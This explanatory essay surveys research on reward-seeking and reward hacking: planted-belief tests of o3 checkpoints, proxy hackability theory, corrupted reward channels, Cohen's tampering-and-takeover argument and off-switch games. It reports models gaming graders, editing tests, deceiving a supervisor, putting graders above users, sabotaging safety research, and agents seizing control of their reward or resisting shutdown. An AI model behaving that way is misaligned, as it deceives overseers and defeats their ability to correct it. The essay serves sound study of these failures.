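A late checkpoint might have a larger gap simply because it thinks about the documents more, which it does to some extent. On ten of the evaluations, among the fifth of transcripts with the longest reasoning, the late checkpoint mentioned claims from the documents in about 11% of transcripts and the early one in about 1%. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only transcripts that recalled those claims correctly, but on these ten evaluations, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's transcripts did so.

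When the models mentioned the documents, they almost always mentioned the grader and hardly ever the other authorities. This may be part of reward-seeking, since a model that cares about its grader would think of it often. But months of training on unit tests might also make a model think of graders during any coding task, whatever it cares about. The researchers suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely associated with coding, but they haven't yet run that test.

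The method also requires a model to learn false beliefs and recall them during a task. If it fails to do either, its gap will be small however strongly it tries to satisfy its grader. The models often failed to recall the beliefs in complicated tasks. Fine-tuning could also have side effects, and the researchers didn't compare the models before and after on a broad range of unrelated prompts.

A model might also realise that the beliefs are planted. The researchers used other AI models to scan about 80,000 transcripts for signs of suspicion, then read the flagged ones. They found one case, in which a model wondered whether what it knew about the grader might be a "red herring". The scan could only find doubts that a model wrote down, and the researchers aren't sure the method will keep working on more capable models.

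The researchers also tried stating the grader's preference in the prompt, which takes much less work. The o3 checkpoints again leaned towards the grader, but the lean didn't consistently grow with training. The researchers suspect that models recognise an explicit conflict between authorities as a test. One transcript from GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, includes reasoning about whether the stated preference was a trap. When the user's message contained the conflict, GPT-5.5's gaps in favour of the grader were 19 and 40 points. They fell to −9 and −5 after the researchers added a short line that tends to make models reason about being tested.

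The researchers conclude that prompts can detect reward-seeking but can't measure how much there is. Part of their argument is circular, because they expected reward-seeking to grow during training and trust the method that found growth over the one that didn't. The reversal in GPT-5.5 is a better argument, because a measurement that changes sign when someone adds one line is unreliable whatever the right answer is.

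### Is any of these models a reward optimiser?

A model can follow its grader against its developers' wishes and still fall well short of Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. To refute Turner's 2025 prediction that ordinary training won't produce one by itself, somebody would have to publish a result that meets three criteria:

1. Given a clear choice between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, the system chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
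2. The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning. Nobody instructed the system to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by editing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended solution to the task isn't enough.

A second prediction is harder to refute, because researchers would also have to rule out that the model is only acting out stories about AIs that crave reward. They could do this, for instance, by repeating the result with a model whose training data contained nothing about AI.

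The best-known earlier evidence is Anthropic's 2024 experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which language models occasionally rewrote their own reward function. Turner counts 8 such cases in about 33,000 trials. Those cases meet the third criterion, but the rate is far below 70%, and the specially designed series of training tasks was not standard. Turner regards the rarity as support for the prediction. That is fair for the model in the study, but developers have since trained models with far more reinforcement learning.

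The o3 checkpoints do better on the second criterion. Their tendency to side with the grader grew during a real training run, and the documents researchers added later contained no examples of reward-seeking.

The o3 evidence is suggestive on the first criterion. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it left the task unfinished 91% of the time, which looks like choosing reward over the task. But a model might also leave the task unfinished to keep a promise it had made. In another test, a user asked for a random odd number while a stray block of text revealed that a grader rewarded even numbers, and a late checkpoint answered 4. This example is clearer, but it is a single transcript. The o3 checkpoints acted to satisfy the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts across the researchers' tests for reward-seeking. Not all of those tests offer the choice that Turner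 describes, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 70%.

The third criterion is the main obstacle. In the experiments with planted beliefs, the o3 checkpoints did what they believed the grader would reward and didn't try to change the grader. In other tests, they read grading scripts in up to a third of runs, but reading a script doesn't alter the reward.

Redwood's cheating models come closest to reward-seeking, since the test files they edited helped produce their reward. Whether this counts depends on whether the files are part of the task or part of the scoring system. The hovering robot hand was hard to classify for the same reason. Turner could also reply that Redwood's training had directly rewarded editing the files, so doing it was a learned habit and not evidence that the models value the reward signal.

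In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked, not to steal answers. An agent that only wanted to pass its task would also have reason to learn how the scorer worked, so the finding doesn't show whether the agents valued the score itself.

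None of these results meets all three criteria, so Turner's prediction stands for now. But the criteria are strict, and a model can be a serious problem without meeting them. The late o3 checkpoint, for example, deceived a supervisor to get a passing grade but did not tamper with the grader.

### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research argues that the focus on reward is too narrow. Training and testing select some patterns of behaviour and discard others. "Fitness" means success in that selection, and a fitness-seeker is a model that aims to be selected, or aims at something that leads almost directly to selection. Reward is one such aim, and Redwood describes two others in detail.

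The classic reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. A second kind of fitness-seeker cares only about the return that follows its current action. Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of an episode, so every action has the same return and the two kinds behave identically.

Seeking reward for the whole episode and seeking it only for the current action can lead to different choices if developers score each step separately. Suppose a model first writes a plan and then the code, and training judges the plan only by a reviewer's score. A neat plan scores 5 and leads to code that scores 2. A rough plan scores 3 and leads to code that scores 10. A model that seeks reward for the whole episode chooses the rough plan, for a total of 13 instead of 7. A model that seeks reward only for the current action chooses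 the neat plan, for a score of 5 instead of 3. Redwood thinks this narrower aim might be safer, since a model could hardly seize power in a single action, but warns that the model might still collude with itself across actions.

The third kind, which Redwood calls a deployment influence-seeker, aims to be the model that its developers deploy and will give up reward if that helps. It resembles a schemer, a model that behaves well in training to protect some long-term goal, but an influence-seeker seeks influence as an end in itself and over a shorter period.

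The planted-belief method can't separate these motives. A reward-seeker follows the grader because it wants the grader's approval. An influence-seeker or a schemer would also follow the grader, as long as it believed good grades kept it in use. All three could have the same gap. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't distinguish a model that values approval in itself from one that uses it as a means.

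The method might do better with another case on Redwood's list, a model that sees itself as a helpful assistant but has come to believe that users want whatever the grader rewards. The documents state that users want the opposite. If the model believes the documents, it should do what users want rather than what the grader rewards, and its gap should be small or negative.

Redwood suggests exposing reward-seekers with "honest tests". Developers would offer a model real control over its own training process inside an isolated computer system, and truthfully tell it what they were doing. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers will then not deploy it. An influence-seeker should refuse, because it wants to be deployed.

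Honest tests work only if the model believes the offer. A reward-seeker might expect the developers to interrupt and penalise it, and so refuse too. Redwood warns that training against the models that accept could make this problem worse, because the training might teach reward-seekers to distrust such offers, or might favour influence-seekers, which never accepted them.

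## What goes wrong when an agent maximises a reward that people wrote?

An agent that pursues its reward will do what people want only as far as the reward matches what they want. In 2016, researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points. The agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets over and over, and it scored highly while losing every race.

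The points were a proxy reward, a reward function that stands in for what its designers want. Almost any reward people write for a complicated task is a proxy, so designers need to know which proxies are safe to optimise.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) for its expected return under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

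J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and no improvement on the proxy can ever make things worse.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three, so the true reward is 1 for each clean room. One proxy reward counts only the attic, and another counts the attic and the bedroom.

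| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Attic-only proxy | Attic-and-bedroom proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. The attic-and-bedroom proxy is unhackable because it never reverses the owner's ranking of any two of the eight possible combinations of clean rooms, though it sometimes ties two that the owner ranks differently or gives different scores to two that the owner ranks equally.

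Small changes in what the owner wants can make a safe proxy unsafe. A proxy that scores each of the three rooms as 1 is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though together they are worth only 2.5.

Even the attic-and-bedroom proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten. Its average true reward is 1.9 and its average proxy reward is 0.9. If it switches to cleaning only the attic every day, the proxy reward rises to 1 but the true reward falls to 1.

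Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment. A pair of rewards is unhackable over all stochastic policies (policies that may involve chance) only if both rank every policy in the same order or one gives every policy the same value. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two rewards rank policies differently, some small shift in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other, and an agent that can randomise can make that shift. A robot with only eight fixed routines has to jump from one to another, and it may be that none of those jumps does any harm.

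Skalse and colleagues showed that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do. If the true reward is changed gradually until two policies swap places in the ranking, some policies will tie before any have swapped. The reward at that point is a safe proxy. It ties some policies that the true reward separates, but never reverses their order. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies, or to policies with only a little randomness, doesn't guarantee such a proxy, because the policy can still shift slightly in every direction.

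The definition is very strict. Once randomness is allowed, the attic-and-bedroom proxy counts as hackable, even though a robot that fully maximises it always cleans at least two of the three rooms, which most owners would accept. The definition also counts reversals that no training run would find. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change and score badly on the dishes. Skalse and colleagues accept that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite an experiment with hand-written proxies for nine settings, in which optimising the proxy led to hacking in five.

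The theorem is more worrying for people who hope to specify a narrow task and leave everything else out, because the reward for that task is a hackable proxy for everything they care about.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

A proxy reward often works well for a while and then fails. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses geometry to explain this early success and later failure.

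A hypothetical robot can clean the kitchen, clean the bedroom or do nothing at each step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the discounted number of steps is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which a policy divides among the three actions. The owner values a step in the kitchen at 1 and a step in the bedroom at 2, but the proxy reward swaps these values. The robot starts out idle 60% of the time, and training then changes its policy in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

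| Stage of training | Kitchen | Bedroom | Idle | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| No idle time left | 8 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

At first, the robot replaces idling with work in the kitchen, which raises both the proxy and the true return. Once it has no idle time left, it can raise the proxy further only by taking time away from the bedroom, which lowers the true return.

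Every policy here is a point in a triangle whose corners are "always kitchen", "always bedroom" and "always idle". Each reward function is a direction across the triangle, and its return increases as the policy moves in that direction. The directions of the proxy and the true reward are 60 degrees apart. Because this is less than 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction also increases the true return. But once the policy reaches the edge of the triangle, the proxy return can only keep increasing if the policy moves along the edge. That direction is 120 degrees from the true reward's, so the true return falls.

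Larger problems have the same structure with many more dimensions and edges. Each time the policy reaches an edge it turns, and it may turn away from the true reward. This explains why the true reward is more likely to fall with more optimisation, and less likely to fall when the angle between the two rewards is small. It also explains why the true reward sometimes never falls, since every turn may be harmless.

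Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, including grids, cliffs and branching trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They generated the pairs of rewards at random, so the figure doesn't estimate how often rewards written by people fail in this way.

They also derived a rule for when to stop training. The designer first has to estimate θ, the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward. Training should stop when

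proxy gained per unit of distance moved < sin θ × the fastest possible gain

In the robot example, sin 60° is about 0.87. The proxy rises at the fastest possible rate until the idle time runs out and at half that rate afterwards, so the rule stops training at that point, where the true return is 12. A designer who wrongly believed the angle was less than 30 degrees would have continued training.

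The rule prevented the fall in all of the paper's experiments, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ might begin to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

People can still end up better off than they started after the true return falls from its peak. The robot's true return ends at 10, up from 6. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example where the outcome depends on the starting point. Suppose people value happiness x plus beauty y, limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20, and neither x nor y can fall below 0. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. The total is then lower than at the start if they began with 3 units of each, but slightly higher if they began with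 2 of each.

Beauty drops to its minimum in both cases. Neth discusses Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's (2020) proof that, in models of this kind, maximising a proxy drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level. The harm therefore depends on how low that level is and how much people had to lose.

### Rewards from a faulty channel

So far, the agent has received exactly the reward that the written rule assigns. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) also considers sensor faults, software bugs and deliberate interference. In one of its examples, a household robot gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because standing there short-circuits its reward sensor.

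In their model, each state has a true reward and a corruption function, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. The agent's task is to collect true reward, but it sees only the observed reward. The boat's lagoon fits this model, with a high observed reward and a true reward of 0.

An agent with a possibly faulty reward sensor can't reliably maximise the true reward without some knowledge of the possible faults. Suppose a robot has 100 steps to divide between standing in the shower and baking cakes, and observes a reward of 1 per step in the shower and 0.2 per step for baking. Its sensor may be accurate, or it may turn every true reward r into 1 − r.

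| Activity | Observed reward | True reward if the sensor is accurate | True reward if the sensor inverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baking | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The two true rewards for each activity add up to 1, so the robot loses in one case whatever it gains in the other. It gets 80 less than it could have if it stays in the shower and the sensor inverts, or if it bakes and the sensor is accurate. If it divides its time equally, it gets 40 less either way, and no plan can guarantee a smaller loss.

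The general result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case loss of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with one where the true rewards are inverted, much as Armstrong and Mindermann paired an agent that maximises R with one that minimises −R.

Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because a signal that could be wrong in any way carries no information. Designers usually know more than that. They may be sure, for instance, that the sensor works in their own laboratory and fails in only a few other places. But even with limits like these on the corruption, and in environments chosen to be easy, agents that used probability theory to allow for it could still do almost as badly as possible. An agent needs information from outside the readings to know which ones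 to trust, and some of the remedies in the next section supply it.

### The box and the camera

The robot in the shower found a fault by accident. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for one, even if its reward perfectly matched what people wanted.

The Conversation article *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* sets aside the problem of a badly written reward with a thought experiment about a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses about its reward, either that it is the number on the box or that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding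 a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box displays 0.6 and the agent receives 1, the box hypothesis is false. From then on, the agent will try to control what the camera sees.

In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen set out six assumptions behind the argument.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
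2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands the value of finding things out.
3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers want, here the box.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. If it has enough possible actions, some course of action would probably give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can probably beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

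A numerical example shows how the first four work together. Suppose the agent loses 1 unit of reward by running the test and expects to receive 1,000 more rewards. If the camera hypothesis is right, the paper will raise each reward from 0.6 to 1, a total gain of 400. The test is worthwhile if the agent thinks the camera hypothesis has a probability above 1 in 400. If the agent cares only about its next two rewards, it can gain at most 0.8, so it will never run the test.

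Under the last two assumptions, the trick with the piece of paper leads to catastrophe. People would remove the paper or switch the agent off, so an agent that maximises long-term reward has to stop them. Even then, it could always use more energy to slightly raise the probability of keeping its reward, for example from 0.999999 to 0.9999999 by building a defence against comets. The Conversation article concludes that such an agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth and win.

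The same problem can arise without the magic box. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that gets its reward when a camera detects a smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person to the camera.

An obvious fix is to show the agent the paper during training and press a button to tell it that the paper doesn't count. Cohen answers that the agent could add this exception to the camera hypothesis, because "what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button" fits the new data just as well. He grants that enough exceptions like this might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and wants researchers to investigate this.

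### Which assumptions fail?

Cohen names some exceptions. The third assumption probably fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that scores simulated games. The fourth fails for short-sighted agents, as in the example with two rewards. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

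Turner's objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* comes before any of the six. The argument assumes that the agent chooses actions for the reward it expects, but training may not produce such an agent. Cohen replies with an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be trying to do, and it can then interfere with what it observes. The network that tracked the better of two levers already does the first of these. The reply is weaker for a model that learned a fixed goal in training, such as writing code that works, and doesn't use a score to work out what its goal is.

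The fifth assumption is hard to test safely. Cohen's interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it is very hard, and added that an agent too weak to succeed would have good reason to behave, because people would shut it down if it did anything that looked bad. If this is right, we can learn little about stronger agents from the good behaviour of weaker ones. Using other AI systems as guards may not help either. Cohen thinks a much more capable agent could offer them maximum reward for staying out of its way, and that they would accept if they also pursued reward.

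The claim that such an agent would be insatiable is easier to dispute. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that many unintended wishes, including some forms of reward-seeking, may take very little to satisfy. If a model only wants a grader to give it a high score on its current task, developers can give it that score. But an agent that wants the highest possible certainty of reward for a million years would still have a reason to resist people, whatever score they promised it.

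### Gaming in recent models

Nobody has built an agent that satisfies all six assumptions. There is plenty of evidence from current models, mostly about specification gaming. Every frontier model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested in 2026 gamed its tasks at least sometimes.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* includes a transcript in which a checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 found a hidden grading script in its workspace. The script checked for a particular way of processing text, so the model added that to its code, although it was irrelevant to the task. In another transcript, a checkpoint explicitly prioritised graders over users' instructions. Both examples were hand-picked from unreleased checkpoints, so they don't show how common such behaviour is in released models.

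Cheating may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage safety research.

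In the robot example, the robot spent too much time in the kitchen because the bad reward favoured being there. In Anthropic's experiment, the damage spread to situations that the reward didn't cover, which goes beyond anything in the geometry of proxies. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* suggests one explanation, that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task.

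If so, closing the gap between what developers ask for and what they reward should help. "Inoculation prompting" does this by telling the model during training that the cheat is allowed. It reduces the wider misbehaviour, though later work found that it can still have undesirable effects. The Anthropic team gave the model knowledge of cheats and chose tasks where they worked, so their study shows that cheating can lead to worse behaviour, but not how often it would in ordinary training.

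These results provide little evidence for Cohen's last two assumptions, because a model can cheat on coding tests and misbehave in other ways without being able to take lasting control of its reward or defeat people who try to stop it.

### Useful systems from imperfect rewards

A reward can be useful without being perfect. Even when the cleaning robot maximised a proxy that had its owner's priorities backwards, it did more good than it had at the start. If the proxy were slightly better, giving 1.9 for the kitchen and 2 for the bedroom, the robot would end up always cleaning the bedroom, which is the owner's ideal, even though the proxy would still greatly overvalue the kitchen.

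Some evidence suggests that better graders help with language models too. Karwowski and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, who trained language models against learned reward models and measured the results with a more trusted "gold standard" reward. The gold standard reward still rose and then fell, but the pattern was less pronounced when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

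Developers can also limit what the agent optimises. On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner explained a method that rewards each action for its immediate results and for a human overseer's opinion of where it will lead. Suppose a coding agent weakens a test file, which earns nothing, and then collects a reward of 10 on its next step. With γ at 0.9, ordinary training credits the first step with 9. Lindner's method credits that step only if the overseer approves of it. Lindner says the steps models take to set up such tampering usually look very strange to people.

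The overseer would have to recognise good plans as well as bad ones, because a good first step that looks pointless would also go unrewarded. The method doesn't stop cheating that takes a single step, such as writing an answer that only looks right.

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice with some care. That claim is harder to defend now that frontier models game their tests so often, though many of those models are still very useful. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

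Such a check requires some other way to judge what the agent does. The stopping rule does too, because a designer can't choose θ without some idea of how far the proxy is from the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements. These may be too expensive to use at every step of training, but a designer might need only a limited number to estimate one angle.

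## Could an agent be built that pursues what people mean by a reward?

Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot gives it a score out of ten every evening. One robot might pursue high scores, while another might pursue a clean house and treat the scores as a guide to what the owner means by clean. The two behave alike as long as the owner inspects every room. But if the owner never looks under the carpets, the robot that pursues high scores can hide dirt there and still score well.

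People have proposed ways to build both. The robot that wants scores is probably easier to build, because it only has to care about something its owner can point to.

### An agent that wants the button pressed

Steven Byrnes's essay *Reward button alignment* describes a simple way to build such an agent. Programmers connect the reward function to a physical button on a wall, press it a few times so that the agent learns to pursue presses, and then offer more presses in return for work. Byrnes calls this a terrible plan but expects people to try it.

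The essay describes an agent that doesn't exist yet, which would plan with a detailed model of the world and score its plans with a learned value function. The agent needs to see the person press the button, perhaps on a video feed. Because the press reliably comes just before the reward, it gains a high value, as the tone before the juice did. After a few presses, an agent that already understands the world could plan ways to get more. Byrnes compares this to how one delicious meal at a restaurant is enough to make a person book a table and work out which bus to take. Strictly speaking, the agent would want the press rather than the number it produces.

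The builders would get an agent that works hard at anything they can check. In one of Byrnes's examples, the owner gives the agent $100,000 and promises to press the button if the account later yields $1 billion. After withdrawing the money, the owner waits a year while lawyers and accountants look for crimes or other tricks. The owner doesn't need to understand how the agent made the money.

The arrangement lasts only until the agent finds an easier way to get the button pressed, such as manipulating the owner or taking the button, as in Cohen's argument about agents that seize control of their reward. Byrnes isn't sure what the agent would do after that. It might force people to keep pressing the button, or build a robot to press it.

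The builders could ask the agent to design a better method before then, promising to press its reward button if it produces a good plan for making AI systems safe. Byrnes objects that experts already disagree about which plans would work, so the agent could earn the reward with a plan that is merely convincing. The builders could have a second copy of the agent criticise the plan and reward whichever copy argues better, but both copies would gain from taking over the buttons together. Byrnes also expects that the agent would find it easier to escape than to solve the safety problem.

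Byrnes quotes a scheme from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that tries to make rebellion unattractive to an agent. The agent values secret number sequences, or tokens, which its owners release one at a time and can destroy. The next token provides 99% of all the value the agent could ever get, the one after provides 99% of the rest, and so on. Suppose that rebelling carries a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperating a 1% risk. If all the tokens together are worth 1, the extra risk lowers the agent's expected value by about 0.01. The later tokens together are worth only 0.01, and the agent would get most of them by cooperating, so it cooperates. But Bostrom pointed out that the agent might not trust its owners to release the tokens, and that the scheme assumes people can tell whether the agent's work is good for them. Byrnes adds that nobody currently knows how to simply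 give an AI a chosen goal like this.

Turner has suggested a more direct method for language models, telling them to maximise reward. To make the aim last, a developer could have a model do tasks under that instruction, then train it on the results with the instruction removed. Turner is betting that this would work but reports no experiment. If it did, researchers could test their measurements on a known reward optimiser. But the model might take "maximise reward" to mean "do well", in which case it would never choose reward over the task. If it took the instruction literally, it would have a reason to exploit every mistake in the grading.

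### Judging the future by today's reward

An agent that wants what the reward stands for would have no reason to exploit such mistakes. Part of building such an agent is removing its motive to tamper with the reward. Everitt and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with an early solution, from 2007, in which the agent predicts the outcome of each plan and scores those outcomes with its current reward function.

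Suppose the agent in the grid world could rewrite its rule to give 100 for each rock instead of −1. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive expects 100 per step from rewriting the rule and pushing in a rock. An agent that scores the same future by the current rule expects −1 per step, so it has no reason to rewrite the rule. Turner's raspberry-seeker avoids the blueberry for much the same reason. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls scoring futures by the current rule an elegant solution. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had suggested a similar one, which gives an agent negative reward for planning to replace its reward function.

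Sticking to the current reward rule is a problem if that rule is wrong. In another of Everitt and colleagues' grids, the rule at first rewards rocks by mistake. A user in the grid will correct the rule if the agent comes by, and the agent can also change the rule by stepping on certain squares.

| How the agent plans | What happens to the rule | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | The agent makes both rocks and diamonds worth +1 | Both |
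| By today's rule, allowing for how a new rule would change its later actions | The agent avoids the user to protect the rule | Rocks |
| By today's rule, as if that rule would guide all its later actions | The user corrects it | Diamonds |

The last agent doesn't seek or avoid correction, because it plans without considering how a correction would change its behaviour. It follows its route past the user and starts collecting diamonds once the rule changes. For the same reason, it won't protect a good rule from accidents. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the reward function, for instance, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

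The harder part is writing a rule that can score a predicted future. If the rule counts diamonds in the predicted camera image, the agent can raise its score by taping pictures of diamonds to its lens, without changing the rule. Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's remedy, which applies the rule to the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are. An agent that remembers taping up the pictures doesn't believe it has more diamonds, so its score doesn't rise.

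But the beliefs of a learned world model are lists of numbers that nobody designed. One model might encode "90% sure the diamond is in the goal area" as (0.9, 0.1) and, after more training, encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A rule that gives the first number as reward would then give 0.1 instead of 0.9, although nothing in the world had changed. Planning also makes small mistakes in the rule matter more. If an agent compares 10,000 plans, and the rule correctly scores the best one at 10 but mistakenly scores a single useless one at 50, the agent will choose the useless one.

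Everitt and colleagues derived these results from causal diagrams and left experiments for later. Their designs remove a motive for tampering, but the researchers note that people still have to specify a good reward. The designs also require an agent that scores predicted futures with an explicit rule, and a language model trained with REINFORCE doesn't necessarily contain such a rule.

### An agent that isn't sure what people want

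An agent could also treat its reward as unknown and look for evidence about it, as the evidentialist agent does with its innate signals. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive reward according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows that function at the start.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches a person who acts as if alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this isn't the best way for the person to act in the game, because the person can also use actions to teach the robot. In a simulated cooking task from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person sometimes does best by waiting, since picking up an ingredient might make the robot guess the wrong recipe. Robots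 that expected such signals did better than robots using the ordinary method, but the paper says its methods are still far from handling the real world.

Inverse reward design also treats a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. Suppose a designer wrote "diamonds +1, rocks −1" for grids that contained only diamonds and rocks, and the robot now finds cut glass. The designer would have written the same rule whether glass was precious or dangerous, so the rule is no evidence about glass. A robot that reasons this way can leave the glass alone or ask, whereas one that takes the rule literally treats glass as worth 0.

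Uncertainty can also give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) sets the value of switching off at 0. Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. A person who knows which case is true will allow the action when it is worth +10 and stop it otherwise, so proposing it is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6.

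Asking someone who always decides correctly is never worse than acting at once, because the person only removes the bad outcomes. But people make mistakes, and the robot may become more confident. The table also includes a person who decides wrongly 10% of the time and a robot that is 95% sure its action is worth +10.

| Robot's choice | Robot 60% sure | Robot 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 |
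| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a person who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Ask a person who errs 10% of the time | 4.6 | 8.45 |

The confident robot does slightly better by not asking the fallible person. If it asks anyway and the person reaches for the switch, the robot lowers its estimate of the chance that the action is good from 95% to 68%. By its calculation the action is still worth about +0.4, so it would rather carry on. The robot was designed to learn what people want, but learning this can remove its reason to obey them.

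This gives the person a slightly better result on average if the robot's 95% is justified, but it is a serious flaw if the figure comes from a bad starting assumption. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent may ignore a correction it judges uninformative, and that this judgment may be mistaken if its model of people is wrong. In the extreme case, a robot that gives the true reward function a probability of zero can't learn it from any amount of evidence, and will treat every press of the switch as human error.

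The robot can't learn the right model of people from data alone, because it never observes the true reward. Its designers have to specify how people's actions relate to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann ran into the same problem when they tried to separate people's preferences from their mistakes. Designers usually choose the noisy-choice rule, but that rule doesn't describe signals the robot has tampered with. A robot that seeks information might also get it in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating its owner.

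Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no such model of people. The agent pursues the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. But it may ignore a real correction that people wouldn't have made in that imagined history. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining uncertainty with the indifference of the diamond-collecting agent in the table. The agent would learn from people as long as that works, but would have no reason to stop them from replacing its way of learning. This would be a good safeguard against wrong assumptions, but like the off-switch result, it has been worked out only in theory and not in a capable system.

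### Rewards from the world, adjusted by users

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, are less worried about getting the reward right at the start. They think human judgements will limit what AI systems can learn, because a rater who scores an idea before anyone tries it can't recognise a strategy better than the ones they already know. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an agent's actions. For example, a person who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is more informative for a baking assistant than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

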